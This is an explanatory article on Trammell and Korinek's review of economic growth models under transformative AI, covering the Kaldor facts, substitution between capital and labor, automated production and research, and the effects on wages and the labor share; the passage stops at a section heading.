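# Trammell and Korinek's "Economic Growth under Transformative AI"

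## The review, its versions and the economics it uses

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* is a review article by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek. It brings economists' models of artificial intelligence and growth into one mathematical framework. Trammell and Korinek ask when AI would end two regularities of the industrial era, the steady growth of output per person and the steady share of output that goes to wages. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, issued the first version in 2020, and the *Annual Review of Economics* published the latest in 2026. Between these versions, they changed the article's length, its intended readers and some of its conclusions.

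Trammell began the work as a student. Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Phil Trammell on Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2021) introduced him as a graduate student in economics at Oxford and a research associate at the institute. By 2025 he was at Stanford. Korinek is a professor of economics at the University of Virginia who has since worked with the AI developer Anthropic. In June 2025, shortly before the major rewrite of the review that September, the university's business school announced his place on a new council that advises Anthropic on AI's economic impact (UVA Darden, 2025). When Anthropic launched a research arm, the Anthropic Institute, in March 2026 (Campus Technology, *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI*, 2026), it named him among the founding hires, on leave from Virginia to lead work on how transformative AI could reshape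 economic activity. Readers who worry about the connection can check much of the review, since most of its claims follow from equations on the page, though it is harder to check the choice of which assumptions count as standard.

### The Kaldor facts

The two regularities are named after Nicholas Kaldor, who described them in 1957 using British and American data from the mid-19th to the mid-20th century. The first is that output per person, averaged over long periods, grows at a roughly constant rate, about 2 percent a year in the richest economies. The second is that the labor share, the fraction of total output that workers receive as wages, stays roughly constant at around two thirds. The rest goes to the owners of capital. Economists soon found the same pattern in other industrial countries, and it held in the decades after Kaldor wrote.

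Growth theorists came to require models to fit the Kaldor facts. In their October 2023 version, Trammell and Korinek blamed this requirement for the profession's lack of interest in explosive growth, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising. They argued that standard models can produce explosive growth quite easily, but that economists tend to set aside the parameter values that produce it because those values do not fit the industrial record. The same version called AI "transformative" if it causes one or both of the facts to stop holding.

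### Output, substitution and the labor share

Most of the review's models of production start from one formula:

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labor. A is capital-augmenting technology, and raising it has the same effect as adding capital, while B is labor-augmenting technology, and raising it has the same effect as adding workers. Economists call AK effective capital and BL effective labor, and doubling both of these doubles output.

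In competitive markets, firms pay each input its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit brings. The labor share is then (BL/Y)^ρ and the capital share is (AK/Y)^ρ, and the two add up to one.

The results then depend on the substitution parameter ρ, a number no greater than 1 that measures how easily capital replaces labor. It is defined as ρ = (ε − 1)/ε, where ε is the elasticity of substitution. When one input's price falls by 1 percent relative to the other's, buyers increase their relative use of it by ε percent.

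When ρ is below 0, the inputs are gross complements, and the scarcer one limits output. Left and right shoes are the extreme case, since extra left shoes are useless without matching right ones. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes Y = (AK)^a (BL)^(1−a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. Each input's share of output is then constant, as when a household spends a third of its income on rent whether rents rise or fall. When ρ is above 0, the inputs are gross substitutes, and output can keep growing even if only one of them grows. Factory-made and handmade goods are an example. As factory goods became plentiful after the Industrial Revolution, people spent a larger share of their incomes on them. When ρ is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes, and output is AK + BL.

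The table shows what happens when effective capital grows and effective labor does not. To keep the arithmetic simple, each row starts with equal amounts of the two and a labor share of 50 percent.

| Value of ρ | Capital × 10: output | Capital × 10: labor share | Capital × 100: output | Capital × 100: labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (gross complements) | × 1.8 | 91% | × 2.0 | 99% |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | × 3.2 | 50% | × 10 | 50% |
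| 0.5 (gross substitutes) | × 4.3 | 24% | × 30 | 9% |
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | × 5.5 | 9% | × 50.5 | 1% |

In the first row, a hundredfold increase in capital slightly less than doubles output, and workers receive nearly all the income because labor is scarce. In the last row, the same increase raises output about fiftyfold, and workers receive 1 percent of it.

The versions differ on which row of the table describes the present. Trammell and Korinek's 2023 versions cited estimates that put ρ substantially below 0. In September 2025 they were more cautious and wrote only that ρ is not above 0, based on a 2022 review of the evidence by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues. This change matters because at exactly 0, as the second row shows, more capital can raise output without limit. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman have argued that capital and labor are already gross substitutes. Trammell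 and Korinek reject this, partly because growth should then be speeding up and the labor share falling.

### Why steady growth needs labor-augmenting technology

If ρ is below 0 and firms keep adding machines while L and B stay fixed, (AK)^ρ goes to zero, because a growing number raised to a negative power shrinks. Output then approaches [(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), which equals BL. Output per person approaches B, and growth falls toward zero. Better machines do not raise this limit, since a higher A only makes (AK)^ρ shrink faster. Capital's share of income would also fall toward zero, whereas in the developed world it has stayed near one third.

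Capital accumulation does not explain the past two centuries of growth at the other values of ρ either. At ρ = 0, output has no ceiling, but growth slows toward zero as capital accumulates. Above 0, capital can in principle sustain growth by itself, but its share of income then climbs toward 100 percent, which contradicts the second Kaldor fact.

Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1961 that, in this framework, long-run growth in output per person and wages requires growth in B. Suppose B grows at a constant rate g, A and the number of workers are fixed, and people save a constant fraction s of output as new capital. When capital is the scarce input, output is roughly AK and capital grows at the rate sA. If sA exceeds g, capital can keep pace with effective labor, and the economy settles on a path where output, capital and effective labor all grow at g. The ratios between them are then constant, so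 the labor share is also constant and wages grow at g.

If ρ = −1, g is 2 percent and sA is 6 percent, for example, the capital share settles at one third and the labor share at two thirds. The model then reproduces both Kaldor facts.

Uzawa's result gives a condition for steady growth but does not explain why technology should have taken the required form. For an explanation, Trammell and Korinek turned to Daron Acemoglu's 2003 work. Capital accumulates along with output but labor does not, so labor is normally the bottleneck, and inventions that make workers more productive tend to be more profitable to develop.

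For the same reason, if AI only makes capital more productive, in the literal sense of raising A, it has little effect on growth while ρ is below 0 and would, if anything, raise the labor share. To break the Kaldor facts, AI has to do something else, such as make capital a better substitute for labor or take over the research that improves technology.

### Two kinds of growth explosion

The review takes its classification of explosive growth from a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. For example, when capital is a good enough substitute for labor, output eventually grows at the rate sA. If A grows at 2 percent a year, the growth rate of output then doubles about every 35 years. The 2025 version calls this pattern double-exponential growth.

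In a Type II growth explosion, the equations give infinite output at a finite date. Trammell and Korinek explained this in October 2023 with a case in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to its level. If technology takes one period to double, its growth rate has also doubled by then, so the next doubling takes half a period, the one after that a quarter, and so on. The intervals 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 2, so infinitely many doublings happen before time 2. If capital-augmenting technology follows this course, so does output. Trammell and Korinek call this hyperbolic growth in the 2025 version. Doublings also come faster over time in a Type I explosion, but the intervals don't add up to a finite total.

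In the introduction to *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) pointed out that no economy will produce infinite output, and that basic physics rules out even ordinary exponential growth that continues forever. They meant the explosions as benchmarks that an economy might resemble for a while, until land, energy or some other input ran short. The types therefore differ in how growth accelerates before such limits bind, and the equations alone do not determine how long that period would last.

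### Versions of the review

The first version came out in October 2020 as the Global Priorities Institute's Working Paper 8-2020. The Global Priorities Institute (2021) posted the introduction on an online forum on 3 February 2021. Readers needed only some comfort with mathematical notation. The review was meant to teach economists what worried "singularitarians", people who expect runaway technological growth, and to teach singularitarians some economics. Its stated aim was to survey possibilities. AI might lower the growth rate, raise it once and for all, or set off either kind of explosion. Wages might fall, or they might rise more slowly than output, at the same rate or faster.

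An update dated 3 February 2023 kept this plan and was meant for the same readers. By then the introduction used the names Type I and Type II, and the paper had a section on AI in both production and research at the same time, which was not in the 2021 outline.

In October 2023 the review became Working Paper 31815 of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organization whose working papers are a standard outlet for economists. This version moved the Kaldor facts to the front and the lesson on elasticities to an appendix. Its main text is 55 pages long and leads up to a summary table of 25 scenarios, most listed with the papers they came from.

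Korinek (2025) listed the review in his June 2025 CV as requested by the *Annual Review of Economics*, a journal for specialists, and the next version, from September 2025, is written for them. Its main text is 27 pages long. A note on the title page refers readers from outside economics to an older version, which explains the concepts as they come up. The summary table groups 12 scenarios by whether AI automates production, research or both. The article was published in 2026 in volume 18 of the journal, on pages 589 to 611.

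The 2023 table included cases in which AI lowers output because people save less, or lowers growth because rivals copy inventions too quickly for inventing to be profitable. In the 2025 table, long-run growth rises in eleven of the twelve rows, and the effect is ambiguous in the other. Trammell and Korinek now presented "robust findings". The main one was that automating production would by itself speed up growth dramatically and drive the labor share toward zero. They became more cautious about automated research.

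"Robust" here means that a result survives changes in the model's assumptions. Some of the robustness also comes from a change of definition. In the 2023 version, AI was transformative if it broke a Kaldor fact, but in the 2025 version it had to make capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own, which already comes close to implying faster growth. The finding still goes beyond the definition, since it covers how much faster growth becomes and what happens to labor's share, but it does not show whether AI will meet the definition or how soon automation will arrive.

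Trammell and Korinek have declined to assign probabilities to their scenarios. The number of rows in either table reflects which models economists had written down and how finely the review divided them, so it doesn't measure likelihood. In October 2023, a footnote referred readers looking for an estimate to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who gave about a 50 percent chance that growth would rise at least tenfold if AI able to match skilled humans at all cognitive tasks arrived this century. Korinek has kept to the same policy at Anthropic. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) draws on the review's framework for three scenarios up to 2030 and assigns them no probabilities. In the most extreme scenario, American growth reaches 15 percent a year and the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent.

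The review predicts more in words than in numbers. The 2023 abstract called it "likely" that sufficiently advanced AI would both speed up growth and lower the labor share. The 2025 text goes further in one respect, saying that rapid growth with a collapsing labor share will "likely prevail at some point in the future", so long as machines that can do all work are possible at some cost.

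## Automated production: growth, wages and the labor share

When capital and labor are gross complements, a shortage of workers limits how much additional and better machines can raise output. The models of automated production remove that limit. In nearly all of them, growth speeds up and the labor share falls to zero, but wages can rise or fall.

### Raising the substitution parameter

William Nordhaus's 2021 model is the simplest of these. He kept the standard production function and assumed only that AI raises ρ above 0. In October 2023, Trammell and Korinek simplified the original papers to fit one notation and described the effect as a switch between two growth rates. One is sA, the rate at which capital can grow by itself when people save a fraction s of output. The other is g_B, the growth rate of labor-augmenting technology. Output grows at the smaller rate when ρ is below 0 and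 at the larger rate when ρ is above 0, because production can then rely on the faster-growing input alone.

Suppose, for illustration, that sA is 6 percent, g_B is 2 percent and the number of workers is constant. Output then grows at 2 percent before the change and at 6 percent in the long run after it. Wages grow at (1 − ρ) times the growth rate of output plus ρ times g_B, which gives the following long-run rates.

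| ρ | Output growth | Wage growth | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 2% | 2% | constant |
| 0.25 | 6% | 5% | halves about every 70 years |
| 0.5 | 6% | 4% | halves about every 35 years |
| 1 | 6% | 2% | halves about every 17 years |

When ρ is between 0 and 1, workers' share of output shrinks, but their wages grow faster than before because capital becomes plentiful and still complements their work a little. If A also grows, sA keeps rising, causing a Type I explosion. The effect on growth depends heavily on the starting value of sA. If it is 2.5 percent, the same change in ρ would hardly alter growth at first.

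Nordhaus also considered a change in what people buy. Computing power per dollar has doubled roughly every 18 to 24 months. But if computer-made goods are gross complements to other goods, an ever smaller share of capital goes into making them, and cheaper computing adds little to overall growth. If AI made them gross substitutes, nearly all capital would move into computing, and consumption could grow at almost the sum of the growth rates of capital and computing efficiency. The growth rate would rise by a large amount once, but it would not keep rising.

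### Robots that do human work

In Robin Hanson's 2001 model, robots are perfect substitutes for workers from the start. Production is Cobb-Douglas in equipment, labor and a fixed amount of land, and capital can serve as either equipment or robots. Robots are too expensive to use at first, so firms use all capital as equipment. As equipment accumulates, wages rise, and eventually it becomes profitable to turn some capital into robots. Growth then jumps from g_A × a/(1 − a) to g_A × (a + b)/(1 − a − b), where a and b are the output shares of equipment and labor and g_A is the growth rate of capital-augmenting technology.

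Using a slightly more realistic version of the model, Hanson estimated growth of 4.3 percent a year before robots become cost-effective and 45 percent after. He assumed that the cost of effective capital halves every two years, in line with computer chips. In the simplified formulas, both growth rates are proportional to g_A, so slower technical progress would lower both by the same proportion.

Hanson's economy converts output directly into robots. Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray (2017) gave robot-making its own production function, which uses capital and labor. If making robots always requires people, robots raise the maximum level of output, but growth still stops unless technology improves. Nearly all income eventually goes to human workers. Growth continues only if, given plenty of capital, a unit of robot labor put into making robots yields more than one unit of robot labor. Mookherjee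 and Ray call this the von Neumann singularity condition, after John von Neumann's work on self-replicating machines. When it holds, the human labor share goes to zero.

In a model by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff (2012), better robots make an economy poorer. People work when young and save half their wages as capital. In old age they spend both the income from that capital and the capital itself. Better robots lower wages, so the young save less and the next generation has less capital. In Trammell and Korinek's simplified version, a 21 percent improvement in robots lowers wages by 9 percent, and output rises for one period before falling below its old level.

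However, Andrew Berg and colleagues noted evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less of their income than people who live mainly on capital, so a shift of income toward capital should raise saving. In 2025 Trammell and Korinek replied with a theoretical argument that if technology keeps raising the return on capital, investors with ordinary preferences will save enough for their consumption to grow at an ever faster rate. Their argument assumes that investors plan far ahead, whereas savers in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model live for two periods and leave nothing to their heirs.

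### Automation one task at a time

Aghion, Jones and Jones, building on work by Joseph Zeira, divided production into many tasks that are gross complements. Either capital or labor can do a fraction b of the tasks, and only labor can do the rest. When capital is plentiful, firms give all the automatable tasks to machines and spread their workers over the others. At ρ = −1, output then satisfies

1/Y = b²/K + (1 − b)²/L

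If K is very large, the first term is negligible and output is close to L/(1 − b)². Suppose automation halves the number of tasks left to people. Each remaining task gets twice as many workers, and half as many tasks limit output, so output quadruples. In the standard production function, B has quadrupled, while A has fallen because the same machines have to cover more tasks.

Partial automation therefore acts as labor-augmenting technology, the kind steady growth requires. If firms automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks every year, B grows at about 2 percent a year, close to the growth rate of the industrial era. In October 2023 Trammell and Korinek pointed out that this kind of automation may have driven growth for centuries, in which case further AI could simply continue the trend.

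The argument holds only while there is more capital per automated task than workers per remaining task, that is, while K/b exceeds L/(1 − b). The next table uses the same formula with one worker and nine units of capital, both fixed as automation proceeds.

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 68% | 6.5 | 4.3 | 67% |
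| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

Wages rise at first because people concentrate on the tasks that limit output, then fall because too many people crowd into too few tasks. The condition fails once 90 percent of tasks are automated. Beyond that, some people do work that machines can also do, so a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital, and output is K + L. Automating the last tenth of the tasks adds nothing to output until there is more capital, but it lets the economy grow by accumulating capital alone, as in Nordhaus's model at ρ = 1.

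Capital does not stay constant in practice, since automation makes it more profitable. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, therefore studied a race between automation and capital accumulation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task humans can.) They set ρ at −1 and chose other values under which capital alone can sustain growth of 18 percent a year. If firms automate up to 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year, wages in the long run grow twice as fast as automation proceeds, so the fastest wage growth is also 18 percent. Between 9 and 18 percent, capital is the bottleneck and faster automation slows wage growth. Above 18 percent, wages collapse to what a unit of capital earns. In the middle range the labor share goes to zero, because wages grow more slowly than output. (The March 2024 text gives a limit of one, which is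 inconsistent with its own growth rates.)

In those cases, some tasks always remain for workers. Korinek and Suh also simulated full automation within 20 years and within 5, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave for AGI in May 2023. In the 20-year case, wages grow slightly, then collapse before the last tasks are automated, and output growth settles at 18 percent. In the 5-year case, wages collapse after about three years. Another simulation combines a burst of rapid automation with a long tail of tasks that machines cannot do. Wages collapse there too, but they start to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has accumulated to make workers scarce again. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes that automation can lower wages by moving too fast, even if it is never complete.

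The 18 percent is largely an assumption, since it follows from supposing that under full automation a unit of capital produces half its own value in output every year. The level to which wages fall is also uncertain. In 2025 Trammell and Korinek accepted that partial automation raises wages at first, but they showed that the wage after full automation cannot be determined from today's data, because the data do not separate workers' productivity from the weight of their tasks in output. At ρ = −1, doubling both leaves today's output unchanged but quadruples the wage that people would earn once capital was a perfect substitute for labor.

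A common objection is that technology creates tasks as well as automating them. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modeled this process, and Trammell and Korinek agree that forecasting from a list of today's tasks may give too early a date for full automation. But they argue that people have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, so machines that match all of them can do the new tasks too. Korinek and Suh make a similar point about prompt engineering, which did not exist before generative AI but consists of writing, reading and evaluating text.

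### When rising wages make robots profitable

Forecasts of automation usually depend on machines getting better. The 2025 version added a model, inspired by Hanson and by a 2023 paper by Sasaki, in which full automation arrives even if robots never improve. Capital can again serve as equipment or as robots. Let α be capital's share of output before automation, and let θ be the number of workers that one unit of capital replaces when it takes the form of robots. Firms start building robots once

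K/L > α/[θ(1 − α)]

In a growing economy the left side keeps rising. If θ is constant, so is the right side, and the economy eventually crosses the threshold. For example, suppose a robot that replaces one worker costs $1 million and capital has to earn 10 percent a year. Buying the robot becomes worthwhile once the annual wage passes $100,000. If wages are $50,000 and grow at 2 percent a year, that takes about 35 years. At half the price, the robot would break even immediately. Cheaper robots therefore bring automation forward, but rising wages would eventually bring it about anyway. This is the reasoning behind Trammell and Korinek's long-run prediction of rapid growth with a collapsing labor share.

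Growth need not become rapid as soon as robots break even. In the example, capital still earns 10 percent at that point, so if people save a fifth of output, the growth rate sA is only 2 percent, no faster than growth today. Growth speeds up later, as better technology raises what capital can produce. It would accelerate suddenly only if robots were already much better than break-even when they arrived.

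### Land, energy and other fixed resources

Robots need materials, energy and space, and people often object that these will stop the growth. If some resource in fixed supply is a gross complement to everything else, the objection is correct. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 2019 that output then reaches a limit even under full automation, and the resource's owners end up with almost all income. Trammell and Korinek think a limit this hard is far off. Natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income and the share isn't clearly rising, while humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight. They therefore studied the milder Cobb-Douglas case, in which resources slow growth without stopping it. Long-run growth is then

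g_Y = g_A/(1 − ᾱ)

Here g_A is the growth rate of technology that makes all inputs more productive, and ᾱ is the combined share of output that goes to capital and labor. (One sentence in the 2025 paper mistakenly describes ᾱ as land's share.) The formula includes a feedback loop: better technology raises output, capital grows along with output, and the extra capital raises output again. Before automation, this feedback works only through capital's share of output, about 33 percent, so growth is g_A/0.67. After automation, capital also does the work of labor and its share is 95 percent, so growth is g_A/0.05. This is about 13 times as fast, so growth of 2 percent a year would rise to about 27 percent.

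With a fixed resource, growth under automated production settles at a constant rate rather than exploding, and the economy may take a long time to reach that rate. If capital is worth three years of output and people save a fifth of their income, the same equations imply that growth would take at least a century to get halfway from 2 to 27 percent, unless technology improves faster or robots become much cheaper.

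### Why the labor share can vanish while wages rise

The average wage is the labor share times output per worker, so wages rise even as the labor share falls if output per worker grows faster than the share shrinks. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as natives, which corresponds to perfect substitution, native wages return to their old level once investment has caught up with the larger population. If their skills differ, both groups gain from trade, and total native wages must rise. Some natives may still lose if they do the jobs at which immigrants are relatively best and cannot learn other work.

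The comparison assumes that capital and labor are the only inputs. When land or another resource is fixed, adding capital also leaves less of that resource for each unit of capital and labor. If technology augments only capital, wages rise only if ᾱ is greater than ρ. With ᾱ at 95 percent and ρ at 0.5, wages grow about half as fast as output. With the same ᾱ and perfect substitution, wages fall slowly, by about a fifth for a hundredfold rise in output. If technology improves people and machines equally, wages stagnate under perfect substitution.

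Korinek and Suh found a stronger effect of fixed resources in their task model. They assumed that a fixed resource receives 10 percent of income and that firms automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, a pace that would raise wages forever without the fixed resource. Wages in the model peaked after about 10 years, and after 25 years a worker earned no more than a unit of capital. The fixed resource slows capital accumulation, so even slow automation eventually outpaces the growth of capital.

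Better robots can also draw capital away from workers. The 2025 version illustrates this with an economy in which one sector uses only robots and another combines workers with equipment. As robots improve, capital earns more in the robot sector, and its owners move it there until the returns are equal, which leaves each worker with less equipment. Wages rise only if labor-augmenting technology grows faster than α/(1 − α) times the rate at which robots improve, where α is the equipment share in the sector that employs people. If α is one third and robots improve by 10 percent a year, labor-augmenting technology has to improve by more than 5 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek leave the direction of wages open largely because economists cannot say in advance which kind of technology will advance faster.

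Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) has a related result. As computing power expands in his model, wages approach the value of the computing resources needed to reproduce a person's work, and the labor share goes to zero. Wages can stay well above zero if reproducing that work is expensive.

### Could workers keep a share of income?

The labor share matters for control as well as income. In October 2023 Trammell and Korinek said that models with a lasting, significant labor share should reassure people worried about dangerous AI, because in those models the economy still needs humans. They were more worried by models in which capital can grow and improve itself without human input.

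The 2025 version includes one case where production becomes largely automated and growth is rapid, but the labor share stays constant. Machines build other machines without human help, while consumption goods are made with a Cobb-Douglas combination of capital and labor. Workers therefore keep the same share of consumption spending however much capital there is. If capital's share in consumption goods is one third and capital grows at 30 percent a year, consumption grows at 10 percent. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it requires the substitution parameter ρ to be exactly 0 in consumption goods. If ρ is above 0, the labor share falls toward zero, and if it is below 0, consumption growth falls back to the pace of labor-augmenting technology.

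People might also pay for human work for its own sake, as they do at concerts and football matches. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a mild preference for human work could in principle keep the labor share high. If machine-made goods can raise a person's well-being only up to some ceiling, then once people have enough of them, doubling the supply more than halves the value of each additional one. The supply of human labor does not grow in the same way, so labor's share of spending rises, in the extreme case to 100 percent.

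Forethought's essay nevertheless concludes that such preferences will probably slow the fall of the labor share without reversing it. New products keep giving people other things to buy, and as machine-made entertainment improves, people give up more by spending an evening with human performers. The essay compares human work to Coca-Cola's original drink, which had over 50 percent of American soda sales in 1940 and has under 20 percent today, because competitors kept inventing alternatives. A brand is a loose analogy for human company, but a 2023 study by Hubmer, which the essay also cites, offers more direct evidence. He found that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labor-intensive goods. The American labor share still fell as the country grew richer, because new uses for capital outweighed this effect.

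## Automated research: when growth becomes explosive

Automated production speeds up growth because machines can build more machines. Automated research speeds up growth by improving technology, as machines search for better ways to make things, including better machines. This could make growth explosive, but ideas also get harder to find as technology advances, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

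### The research equation

For research, Trammell and Korinek use a semi-endogenous growth model, a type that goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. In these models, ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs a growing number of researchers. The growth rate of technology is

g_A ∝ A^(−β) L^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A now stands for technology in general, and L for the number of researchers, which grows with the population. λ measures how strongly additional research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder progress gets as technology advances. (The 2023 version has 1 − φ in place of β.) Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3. Doubling the number of researchers then doubles the growth rate of technology, but each time technology doubles, it takes eight times as many researchers to maintain the same growth rate.

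For growth to be steady, the right side of the equation has to stay constant. L^λ grows at the rate λg_L, where g_L is population growth, while A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg_A. The two cancel out when

g_A = g_L λ/β

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that λ/β is about one third for the economy as a whole. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology then improves by about 0.33 percent a year in the long run. Actual growth has been faster because the share of people who work in research has also risen, but that share cannot rise forever.

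### Replacing researchers with capital

Now suppose that AI makes capital a gross substitute for labor in research, while production still needs workers. Output is then proportional to AL, and capital grows in line with output. With capital in place of researchers, the equation becomes

g_A ∝ A^(−β) (AL)^λ = A^(λ−β) L^λ

If β is greater than λ, the same reasoning as before gives steady growth of

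g_A = g_L λ/(β − λ)

At λ/β = 1/3, growth rises only from g_L/3 to g_L/2, or from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year in the example. Each doubling of technology still requires eight times as much research. It now also doubles output, and with it the stock of machines, which provides a factor of two. The remaining factor of four has to come from population growth, so progress slows down without it.

If λ equals β, a constant population is enough for exponential growth. If λ is greater than β, each improvement adds more to research than it takes away, and growth is hyperbolic even though production still needs people. Workers would therefore probably keep a positive share of income. The note to the 2025 summary table states these cases with the ratio λ/(λ − β), which does not match the derivation in the text.

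Slow, partial automation can bring the same long-run gain. Suppose research tasks are gross complements with ρ = −1 and the population grows by 1 percent a year. By Trammell and Korinek's October 2023 formulas, automating 0.25 percent of the remaining research tasks each year is then enough to raise technology growth to 0.5 percent. Faster automation doesn't raise long-run growth any further, because capital becomes the bottleneck.

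Growth could be much faster during the transition than these long-run rates. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. Trammell and Korinek calculated that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips of early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years. If all research effort grew that fast, technology growth would approach 28 percent a year even at λ/β = 1/3.

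Such a boom would eventually run into limits. Information-processing equipment accounts for a little under 2 percent of American output, so spending on it could rise at most about sixtyfold, or fewer than six doublings. Further growth would have to come from better chips or a larger economy. But a temporary boom in research could have permanent effects if it led to machines that can do all production work.

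### Why λ could exceed β

The estimate of one third comes from human researchers. In 2025 Trammell and Korinek gave several reasons why machines might do better.

Human researchers have separate brains and communicate slowly. Extra computing power can go into a larger system whose parts exchange information quickly, so less of it may be wasted on duplicated work, which would raise λ.

AI might also lower β by considering more ideas at once. Ajay Agrawal and colleagues made this argument in 2019, based on the theory that new ideas are combinations of old ones. Twenty ideas have about a million possible combinations, and forty have about a trillion. If discoveries grow only with the logarithm of the number of combinations, the model behaves like the standard research equation. Trammell and Korinek showed in 2023 that if AI made discoveries grow with any positive power of the number of combinations,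 a Type II growth explosion would follow. However, the model works only if β is below 1, and Trammell and Korinek took Bloom and colleagues' results to imply a β of about 3.

A third reason comes from Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that researchers' average ability fell as a larger share of the population went into research. They estimate that λ/β would be about three fifths without this effect. AI developers could avoid the decline by running many copies of their best model. At three fifths, automating research would raise long-run growth from 0.6 to 1.5 times population growth. This gain is much larger than at one third, but growth would still not be explosive.

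The highest estimates are for the technologies that AI itself runs on. The efficiency of computer chips has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that develops them, which implies a λ/β of about 5. For AI software, Trammell and Korinek cite a 2025 review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, which found that the computing power required for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than this rise in efficiency, so the ratio is above 1, and the number of virtual researchers could explode without any new chips. Both estimates attribute all progress to the field's own researchers, so the true ratios are lower if chip designers and programmers also benefited from advances elsewhere.

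### What could hold research back

Even a very large number of virtual researchers may need information that only real economic activity generates. AI has advanced quickly partly because developers found ways to use the vast amount of data on the internet. Further progress may require them to record what people learn at work and keep those records up to date. Research would then depend on the size of the economy as well as computing power, and better software alone could not set off an explosion.

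Research may also have to proceed in steps, each depending on the one before. Bloom and colleagues estimated only the ratio of λ to β, so their result is consistent with both being high or both being close to zero. If both are close to zero, ideas hardly get harder to find, but extra researchers hardly help either. Trammell and Korinek represent this with a ceiling on the growth rate that holds however much research effort increases. Automation would bring growth closer to the ceiling, but growth could accelerate indefinitely only if better technology also raised the ceiling.

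Companies may also lack the incentive to use their research capacity. An inventor profits only until someone else invents something better. If inventions came ever faster, the time to profit from each would shrink toward zero, and investors would stop paying for research. Many models of this kind already treat capital as the only input to research and still do not produce explosive growth. In one by Aghion, Jones and Jones, technology develops in two stages, and AI speeds up only one of them. Inventors then have less time to profit from the other stage, and growth falls.

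The incentive problem is the easiest one for policy to change. In 2023 Trammell and Korinek cited an estimate by Nordhaus that innovative firms capture only about 2 percent of the value they create. Governments already fund research because private profits are a poor guide to its value, and they could fund more if AI reduced those profits further.

### Automating production and research together

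If capital also does more of the work in production, each improvement in technology leads to more investment. Suppose production is Cobb-Douglas with a capital share of α, so that output is proportional to AK^α when the population is fixed. In the long run capital grows in line with output, which means that K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the research equation gives

g_A ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

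Growth is therefore hyperbolic if

λ/(1 − α) > β

The next table shows this calculation for the earlier example of λ = 1 and β = 3, in which each doubling of technology requires eight times as much research.

| Capital's share of output (α) | Effect of doubled technology on capital | λ/(1 − α) | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | × 2.8 | 1.5 | slows down |
| 2/3 | × 8 | 3 | exponential |
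| 0.95 | × 1 million | 20 | hyperbolic |

Today's capital share of about one third is below the threshold, while the 95 percent share under automated production with a fixed resource is well above it. Capital would take time to build up, so the last row shows the strength of the feedback rather than the immediate effect of one doubling. If there is no fixed resource, α is 1 and growth is hyperbolic for any positive λ, however large β is.

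The result is quite robust to scarce resources. With these values, growth would stop accelerating only once natural resources received a third of all income, compared with less than 5 percent today. A strict ceiling on the speed of research would matter more, because technology could then grow only at a constant rate and the explosion would be of Type I at most.

In the 2023 version of the review, Trammell and Korinek wrote this condition as γ > 1, where γ = λ/[(1 − α)(1 − φ)]. The two forms are equivalent because 1 − φ is β.

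Trammell and Korinek adapted it from an example in the 2019 chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones. In The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of published evaluations of that chapter, Trammell pointed out that the example implies a Type II explosion whenever both sectors are fully automated. He thought this could have been the chapter's main result, though the chapter did not quite state it. He also found an error in the proof, which Aghion, Jones and Jones later corrected.

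### How the verdict on research changed

In their October 2023 abstract, Trammell and Korinek described automated research as "speeding growth further". By September 2025 they had concluded that it would accelerate the transformation "but may not produce it in isolation", and they kept this wording in the current NBER version's abstract.

The two statements are compatible, because the earlier one describes research added to automated production, while the later one also considers research by itself. The later caution rests on a condition for an explosion and an estimate that falls short of it, both of which were already in the 2023 version. But in that version Trammell and Korinek also suggested that the most dramatic possibilities might come from AI that automates technological development. In 2025 they gave more weight to theories in which extra research effort cannot raise growth indefinitely.

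Trammell and Korinek wrote that automating research alone is more likely than automating production to have only a moderate effect on long-run growth, but also more likely to have an extremely explosive one. Much of this uncertainty is about whether the low estimate for the whole economy or the high estimates for chips and software are the better guide.

### Several technologies at once

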